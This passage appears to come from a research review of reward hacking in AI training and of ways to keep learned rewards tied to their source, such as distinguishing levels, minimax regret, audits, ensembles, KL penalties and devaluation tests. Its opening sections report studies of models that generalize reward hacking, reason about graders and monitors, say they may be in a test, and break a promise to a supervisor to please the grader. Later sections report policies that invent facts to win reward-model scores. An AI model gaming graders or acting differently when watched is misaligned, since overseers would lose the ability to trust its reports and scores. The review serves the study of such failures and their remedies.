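Researchers have tested whether reward hacking, meaning getting a high score in ways the designers didn't intend, spreads beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an open model in coding environments that rewarded hacking. Its hacking rate on separate coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had first learned a written set of principles, including a rule against gaming evaluations, still learned to hack. The behavior clearly generalized to new tasks, but this could reflect either a desire for the score or a general habit of taking shortcuts.

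In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic released *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. One countermeasure partly reduced this effect by making the rewarded behavior less of a departure from the developers' intentions, as the model represents them. The model apparently learned something broader than how to pass particular tests.

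Ordinary reinforcement learning may not have this effect if hacking is rare. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) ran some of the Anthropic study's evaluations on a version of the o3 model from before its safety training and found no misaligned behavior. Successful hacking had remained very rare during that part of o3's training, so the two results don't conflict.

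However, the o3 model wrote more and more about how its work would be graded or monitored. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which it said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tasks. In at least one test, reasoning about oversight increased while total reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the trend. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found this reasoning alongside both aligned and misaligned actions, so a model that thinks about a grader isn't necessarily serving it. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions either rose during training or stayed similarly high.

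Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested whether beliefs about the grader change behavior. They trained two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task.

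| Checkpoint of o3, before safety training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint broke its promise at nearly the 87% rate even before reading any documents, so the documents about completion hardly changed that rate. Most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made the model keep its promise even though it had read that its developers wanted the task finished.

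The researchers found a similar trend in trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Over four checkpoints, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those attributed to users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its choices changed comparatively little over training when two of those other authorities disagreed, so it had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. In a separate open model, training that led to reward hacking raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

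This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on what it believes the grader rewards. But it comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short coding tasks. The o3 checkpoints also hadn't received safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

The method resembles a devaluation test: researchers change a belief about an outcome and check whether behavior changes. A fixed habit would stay the same. But a model may seek the grader's approval as an end or as a means, such as to avoid further modification, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The same difficulty arose with the rats that pressed a lever for a light.

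Turner's definition requires a model to reliably prefer the score when it must choose directly between the score and the task. Højmark and colleagues set up something close to this choice in separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, and two o3 checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of samples. That is too often to dismiss, but it isn't a reliable preference. The figures are also hard to interpret, because a model that recognizes such a test may side with the user only because it expects the grader to reward that.

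## Methods that keep learned value tied to its source

If the coin is always beside a wall during training, an agent earns the same reward by heading for either, so it may learn to head for the wall. The simplest remedy is to move the coin in some training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, their agents ran past it far less often, and moving it in more levels helped further.

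The change has to be big enough that agents do noticeably worse if they follow the wrong rule. In a maze game, the same researchers trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner, then tested them with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. Agents did better in the test if the cheese had moved around within a larger region during training. But they still used the corner as a guide unless that region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner took them close to the cheese and added only a few steps.

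Designers also have to guess which features an agent might confuse. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had shown whether color or shape mattered, and a designer who never thought of the question would not have included levels that separate the two.

### How many such levels an agent needs

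*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, measured how common distinguishing levels must be in training. The researchers use this term for levels in which an agent that pursues the wrong goal can do badly. In their version of Keys and Chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. The rest were distinguishing levels, with 10 keys and 3 chests.

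Under ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, about 10% of the levels had to be distinguishing before agents stopped pursuing surplus keys at the expense of chests. A game in which cheese usually lay in a corner also needed about 10%, while one in which it usually lay on a dish needed about 1%. The share needed therefore varies by game, and CoinRun's 2% can't be assumed for others.

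A theorem in the same study shows why rare counterexamples may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that earns nothing in those levels and the maximum everywhere else falls at most 0.01 short of the best average return, so it passes if training stops once an agent is within 0.01 of the best. In general, if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall, some policy can pass while pursuing the wrong goal perfectly. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. Whether training produces it depends on what the network learns most easily.

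### Searching for the levels an agent gets wrong

Instead of choosing a fixed share of distinguishing levels, designers can have a program look for levels where the agent could have done much better. The study measures this with regret, the best possible return in a level minus the agent's average return there. For policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, with expected return $V$,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

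Minimax-regret training aims for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. The study's other theorem is that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this goal also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of levels from the same set, including mixes it never trained on. This is because, if the agent can see everything relevant about its level, an ideal policy has zero regret everywhere, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, however rare. If the agent can't see everything, the guarantee has to allow for regret that even the best policy can't avoid.

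Searching for mazes with low returns would work less well than searching for mazes with high regret. If walls completely surround the cheese, every agent's return is 0, so a search for low returns would fill training with mazes from which the agent learns nothing. A search for high regret leaves these mazes out because their regret is 0.

The study uses two adversaries, which are programs that choose the levels. The simpler one stores levels with high estimated regret, alternating between sampling new levels to see whether they belong in the store and training the agent on stored ones. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high regret. Neither needs information about which wrong goal the agent has learned. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels accumulate until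 the agent learns to look for the cheese. In the corner game, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels.

The best possible return is usually unknown, so the practical version uses the highest return that any attempt at the level has achieved so far. Suppose a maze allows a return of 3, but the agent wastes so much time on keys that it has never earned more than 1. If it earns 1 again, its estimated regret is 0 but its true regret is 2, so the adversary drops the level that could have corrected the agent. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on Keys and Chests.

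Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate the best return exactly because the games were simple enough for a graph algorithm to solve. Using these exact values, ACCEL worked in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 1 in 100,000. When the original mix had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits created some.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If a designer has added a bonus for picking up keys, minimax-regret training will make the agent collect them more reliably. The designer has to remove the bonus or replace it with a potential-based one.

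### Fresh judgments and audits for reward models

A reward model can also learn to value a feature that merely accompanies good answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Developers could correct this by training the model on comparisons in which the apologetic answer is the worse one. The policy will tend to produce bad apologetic answers as it learns to exploit the error, so the usual remedy is to collect new judgments of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them.

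In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, retraining the reward model each round narrowed the gap between its scores and the true score. This worked best when each new reward model trained on the comparisons from every round. Training on only the latest comparisons, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, did less well. With the best method, the training data grows each round, so the fourth reward model trains on four times as many comparisons as the first, and people would have to supply the new ones.

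Another drawback of keeping all the data is that if people's standards change, the old comparisons will keep biasing the reward model toward outdated values. This experiment could not show that, because it used a larger reward model in place of human judges, so the standard never changed. Fresh judgments also can't correct the judges' own mistakes, such as preferring a confident answer they haven't checked.

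*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead proposes feeding the policy's internal activity into the reward model so that the reward model can adjust as the policy changes. This activity differed between normal answers and those that exploited the reward. It may reveal that the policy has changed, but it alone contains no new information about what people want.

Developers can also check a random sample of answers during training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, using policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They measured true quality by averaging the scores of two larger reward models. Without any checks, 41% to 66% of the policies' gain in score had no matching gain in quality. The policies had learned to produce whatever their reward model scored highly. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained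 on it invented facts in response to at least 97% of questions about things that don't exist. Another gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on it left most factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

In their audits, a checked answer gets its true quality as its reward, minus a fine if the original score exceeded that quality by more than a set limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and an answer with a true quality of 0.5 scores 2. The gap is 1.5, which is 1 point over the limit. If the answer is audited, a fine of 5 per point makes its reward $0.5 - 5 = -4.5$, and a fine of 50 per point makes it $-49.5$. Auditing 20% of answers at the lower fine and 2% at the higher one gives the same average fine, but the results differed. The table shows how often two language-model judges preferred the trained policy's answers to those of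 the model it started from.

| Safeguard | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| 2% random audits, fine of 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% random audits, fine of 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits of suspicious answers, fine of 20 | 73.1% |
| Lower score of two reward models | 61.4% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |

Part of the reason may be that a rare, huge fine lets a few answers dominate an update. Audits of suspicious answers did best, but they became more frequent during training. Wang and colleagues had set the rule to check 5% of the starting model's answers, and it ended up checking 8.2%. Slightly more answers than expected also fell just below the audit threshold, which could mean that the policy was learning to avoid the rule, though the difference from random audits could have been due to chance. All these audits used one family of small models, and the checker was another reward model,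 so the results are weak evidence of how well human auditors would do.

### Combining reward models

Another common safeguard is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores developers combine. If developers use the lowest score, a bad answer earns a high reward only when every model overrates it. This helps only when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models give an honest answer scores of 0.5 and 0.6, and an invented one 1.2 and 0.9. The invented answer still earns the higher reward, because its lowest score is 0.9 and the honest answer's is 0.5.

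In Wang and colleagues' experiment, taking the lower of two reward models' scores gave worse results than no safeguard, and answers grew to an average of 728 words or word fragments. Neither reward model verified facts. Wolf and colleagues' results were more favorable to using the lowest score. It worked much better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million, and by the fourth round it performed nearly as well as the method that kept all the comparisons. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one.

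An ensemble runs every reward model on every answer, which adds time and memory. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection an ensemble gives as partial. This fits both experiments, since an ensemble can reduce errors specific to one model but not errors that all its models share.

More training data reduced the problem more reliably. Wang and colleagues used reward models trained on different numbers of comparisons to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers. The share of the gain in score that had no matching gain in quality fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

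### Staying close to the starting model

Wang and colleagues also compared several strengths of the KL divergence penalty, which keeps a policy near its starting model. True quality ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak with a weak penalty (0.001), but at most 0.007 below with stronger ones (0.01 and 0.05). They ran each setting only once, so the exact difference is uncertain.

The penalty prevented a large fall in quality but did not make the reward model more accurate. At their standard setting of 0.005, the score kept rising after quality had leveled off. The penalty applies to useful and harmful changes alike, and *PIRA* notes that methods of this kind often leave some of the model's potential unused. A policy may also keep a fault from the starting model, because keeping it incurs no penalty.

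### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution. In three series of public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that the use of formatting such as lists rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between answers. It then stayed flat during a final stage with checkable rewards. The final stage apparently stopped reinforcing the formatting but did not reverse the earlier increase.

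A program can reward only what it checks. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a voice assistant that should start using tools while the user is still speaking. Its developers trained it with rewards a program could check, mainly for correctness. Correctness improved, but the assistant acted early less often. In tasks where the user gave the necessary detail early, it used a tool before the user finished 100% of the time before this training and 21% afterward. The developers had to raise the bonus for acting early and train it again.

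Many tasks have no program that can check the answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still uses preference-based reward models for open-ended tasks because nobody can verify those answers automatically. Even with a checker, a correct final answer can follow pages of pointless repetition, as in the mathematics experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

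### Which failure each method can fix

These methods address different problems. A penalty for moving far from the starting model doesn't correct for a change in people's standards, and better training levels can't help an agent whose designer rewards it for collecting keys.

| Method | Stale value | Misattached value | Value in its own right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing levels | Only if they use the current reward | Corrects it when the levels separate the right features | No |
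| Minimax regret | Only if the program uses the current reward | Corrects it if the regret estimates are good | No |
| Fresh judgments | Correct it, unless old comparisons outweigh them | Correct errors that the judges notice | Remove a faulty reward, but the policy must then relearn |
| Ensembles | No | Help if the models make different mistakes | No |
| Penalty for distance | No | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
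| Checkable reward | Corrects it if the checker is current | Corrects it for whatever the program checks | Removes it if it replaces the faulty reward |

Which column a case belongs in depends on the network. When a reward model gives apologies high scores, those scores are misattached value in the reward model, but they give apologies value in their own right for the policy trained on them.

### What continued exchange does for tokens

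The simplest way to keep a token's value current is to let the subject keep spending it. With each exchange, the subject can learn what the token now buys. Capuchins mostly learned this way to ignore tokens that no longer bought food. Fading, by contrast, aims to move behavior onto praise or other rewards, so it changes the source of value instead of keeping the token tied to the original.

Exchanging tokens for rewards corrects learned value that is out of date. It can reveal that value has attached to an accompanying feature instead of the token only if the two sometimes appear separately. For example, trying to spend Wolfe's worthless brass slugs could correct a chimpanzee that valued anything the machine accepted, but not one that valued all white objects, because the slugs weren't white.

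A policy cannot exchange its points for anything. Audits are the closest equivalent to exchange because they check some of the points against a better measure of quality. Frequent small audits resemble ordinary shopping more than rare, severe ones do, which may be one reason they worked better.

### A devaluation test for a trained agent

A devaluation test with a control can show whether a particular agent still values a token after the token stops buying anything useful, which none of these methods can do. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes an animal version in which the control group gets the same treatment with a different food, so the treatment alone can't explain a difference in lever pressing. Carvalho and colleagues report that animals tend to pass this test after moderate training or in complex tasks, and to fail it after extensive training.

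An equivalent test could use mazes with two colors of keys and chests:

1. Train an agent to open red chests with red keys and blue chests with blue keys. Each chest is worth 1. Vary the numbers so that the agent learns to leave surplus keys alone.
2. Make an exact copy of the agent as a control. Put each agent in small rooms with a red chest and a red key already in hand. Red chests are now worth 0 for the test agent and still worth 1 for the control. Neither agent encounters a loose key.
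3. Freeze learning and return both agents to the full mazes. Record how many red and blue keys they collect, and what the critic's estimates are.
4. Turn learning back on, with red chests still worthless for the test agent. Count the episodes until it stops going out of its way for red keys.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* points out that when an experiment measures learning, both copies must start with the same stored experience and the same running statistics in the training algorithm, as well as the same network. Otherwise, differences in the experience or statistics could explain why one copy recovers faster.

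If only the test agent neglects red keys while learning is frozen, it has connected the keys with the chests' new value. It may have done this by planning, or the extra training may have changed network features that keys and chests share. If it neglects blue keys too, the training has disrupted its behavior more generally. If both agents neglect red keys, the small rooms are probably the cause, since the control's red chests were still valuable.

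If the test agent keeps collecting red keys while learning is frozen and stops soon after learning resumes, the keys' learned value was stale. This is the expected result for a purely model-free agent, and the important measurement is the recovery time. The critic may recover before the actor, since the two can learn different things from the same experience.

If the agent never stops collecting keys, researchers should first check that it still opens red chests, because otherwise it gets no evidence that the chests are worthless. They should then check whether the reward code directly rewards collecting keys, and train a new network on the same mazes to see whether the old one has lost plasticity. The test can't show whether the agent values the key's color or its shape, because that requires mazes in which the two no longer go together.

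*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* proposes a similar experiment for language-model agents but does not run it. One copy of an agent would train briefly and an identical copy would train at length before the outcome lost its value. The experimenters would also test whether each copy knew which response earned which outcome. If only the long-trained copy kept responding, and it still knew the outcomes, habit would be the likely cause. If both kept responding and neither knew the outcomes well, weak knowledge would be the explanation. Another copy would only read a description of the training history, to check whether that was enough to produce the same behavior.

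### The closest tests so far

Researchers have run a similar test, the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, with places instead of tokens. An agent first learns that one place is worth 4 and another is worth 2. The value of the first place then drops to 1. While the agent learns about this change, it is confined to a small zone around that place, so it can't revisit the rest of the environment. The experimenters regularly freeze learning and start the agent elsewhere to see whether it now heads for the other place.

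*The LoCA Regret* (2020) tested MuZero, which plans with a learned model and was then among the best programs at Atari games. MuZero adapted better than a standard model-free method but fell well short of the ideal. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) found that two other well-known planning agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also failed to adapt well.

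Three simple planners in a grid world helped show why. All three learned the original task equally well, but only one adapted to the change. It updated the values of randomly chosen states, so the effects of the change could spread through the whole grid. Another updated only the state it was in, and because it was stuck in the zone, the values elsewhere stayed out of date. The third had learned to predict two steps ahead, but its predictions were valid only if it kept behaving as it had before.

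PlaNet and DreamerV2 had a different problem. Both learn from a large store of past experience. When Wan and colleagues kept the old experience, DreamerV2 continued to overestimate the value of the first place. Clearing it let the agent learn the new reward there, but the agent forgot what other places were worth. The choice between keeping and discarding old human judgments is similar.

One solution is to discard old experience only near the change. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) does this by removing the oldest record near each new one, which allowed DreamerV2 to adapt. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) gave agents separate reward predictors for different regions and updated only the predictor for the region whose reward had changed. These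 agents adapted faster than those with local forgetting. The version with a mostly shared network used about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent.

LoCA compares each agent with the best possible return, rather than with a control copy of the agent that gets the same extra training without a change in reward. The original version also measured how much more training an agent needed to recover once it could move freely again. Wan and colleagues dropped this measure because recovery can be faster for reasons unrelated to planning, such as better exploration. Recovery times in the key test would therefore be comparable only between agents with the same network and training procedure.

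Two simulations are closer to the animal experiments. In one, Han, Doya and colleagues (*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, 2024) devalued an outcome for a simulated robot after different amounts of training. Agents with less training were more goal-directed afterward, as less-trained animals are. But the researchers had designed the agent to combine a habit with a plan and rely more on whichever was less uncertain, so an ordinary agent might not show the same pattern.

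*A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* changed an outcome's value from 1 to −1 after 1 to 40 training sessions. One version of the simulation froze all learning and compared agents with and without the change. This is very similar to the part of the key test in which learning is frozen, but the simulation used a lever and food, with no token to collect.

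How long an agent persists also depends on what its training rewarded. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small language models on puzzles that required them to either repeat a failed action or try something else. After reinforcement learning, the models switched more often when switching helped and less often when it didn't, so reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model repeat failed actions. But the puzzles tested choices during a game and didn't measure how quickly a value learned earlier fades once learning resumes.

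None of these experiments combined an exchangeable token, a copied control and a timed recovery. The table compares the animal tests with the closest evidence from machines.

| Animal test | Machine counterpart | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a new response that produces only a cue | Add a switch that produces a key in a maze without chests | Langosco and colleagues did not test this in Keys and Chests |
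| Spoil the food, then test without it | Lower an outcome's reward, then freeze learning | MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 fell short in LoCA; agents with local forgetting or separate reward predictors adapted |
| Compare brief with extensive training | Devalue the outcome after different amounts of training | Han and colleagues found more goal-directed behavior after less training; the language-model version is only a proposal |
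| Present the token repeatedly with no reward | Resume learning and time the fall in pursuit | LoCA measured recovery for places, not tokens |
| Provide more tokens than the subject can use | Put more keys than chests in a maze | Agents collected useless keys; about 10% distinguishing levels largely prevented the failure |
| Offer similar tokens that buy nothing | Separate the coin from the wall | Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure |
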